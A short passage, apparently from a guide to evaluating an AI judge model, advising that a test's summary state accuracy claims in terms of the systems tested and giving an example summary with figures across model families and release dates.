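The test's summary should state its claim in terms of systems. For the design above, it might read: "The judge's average accuracy was 85% on 14 systems from ten families, all released before July 2026. We expect at least 69% on a similar new system. The judge averaged 82% on six systems released since then, but six are too few to rule out a decline." Readers can then tell how much a newer model differs from the systems tested.
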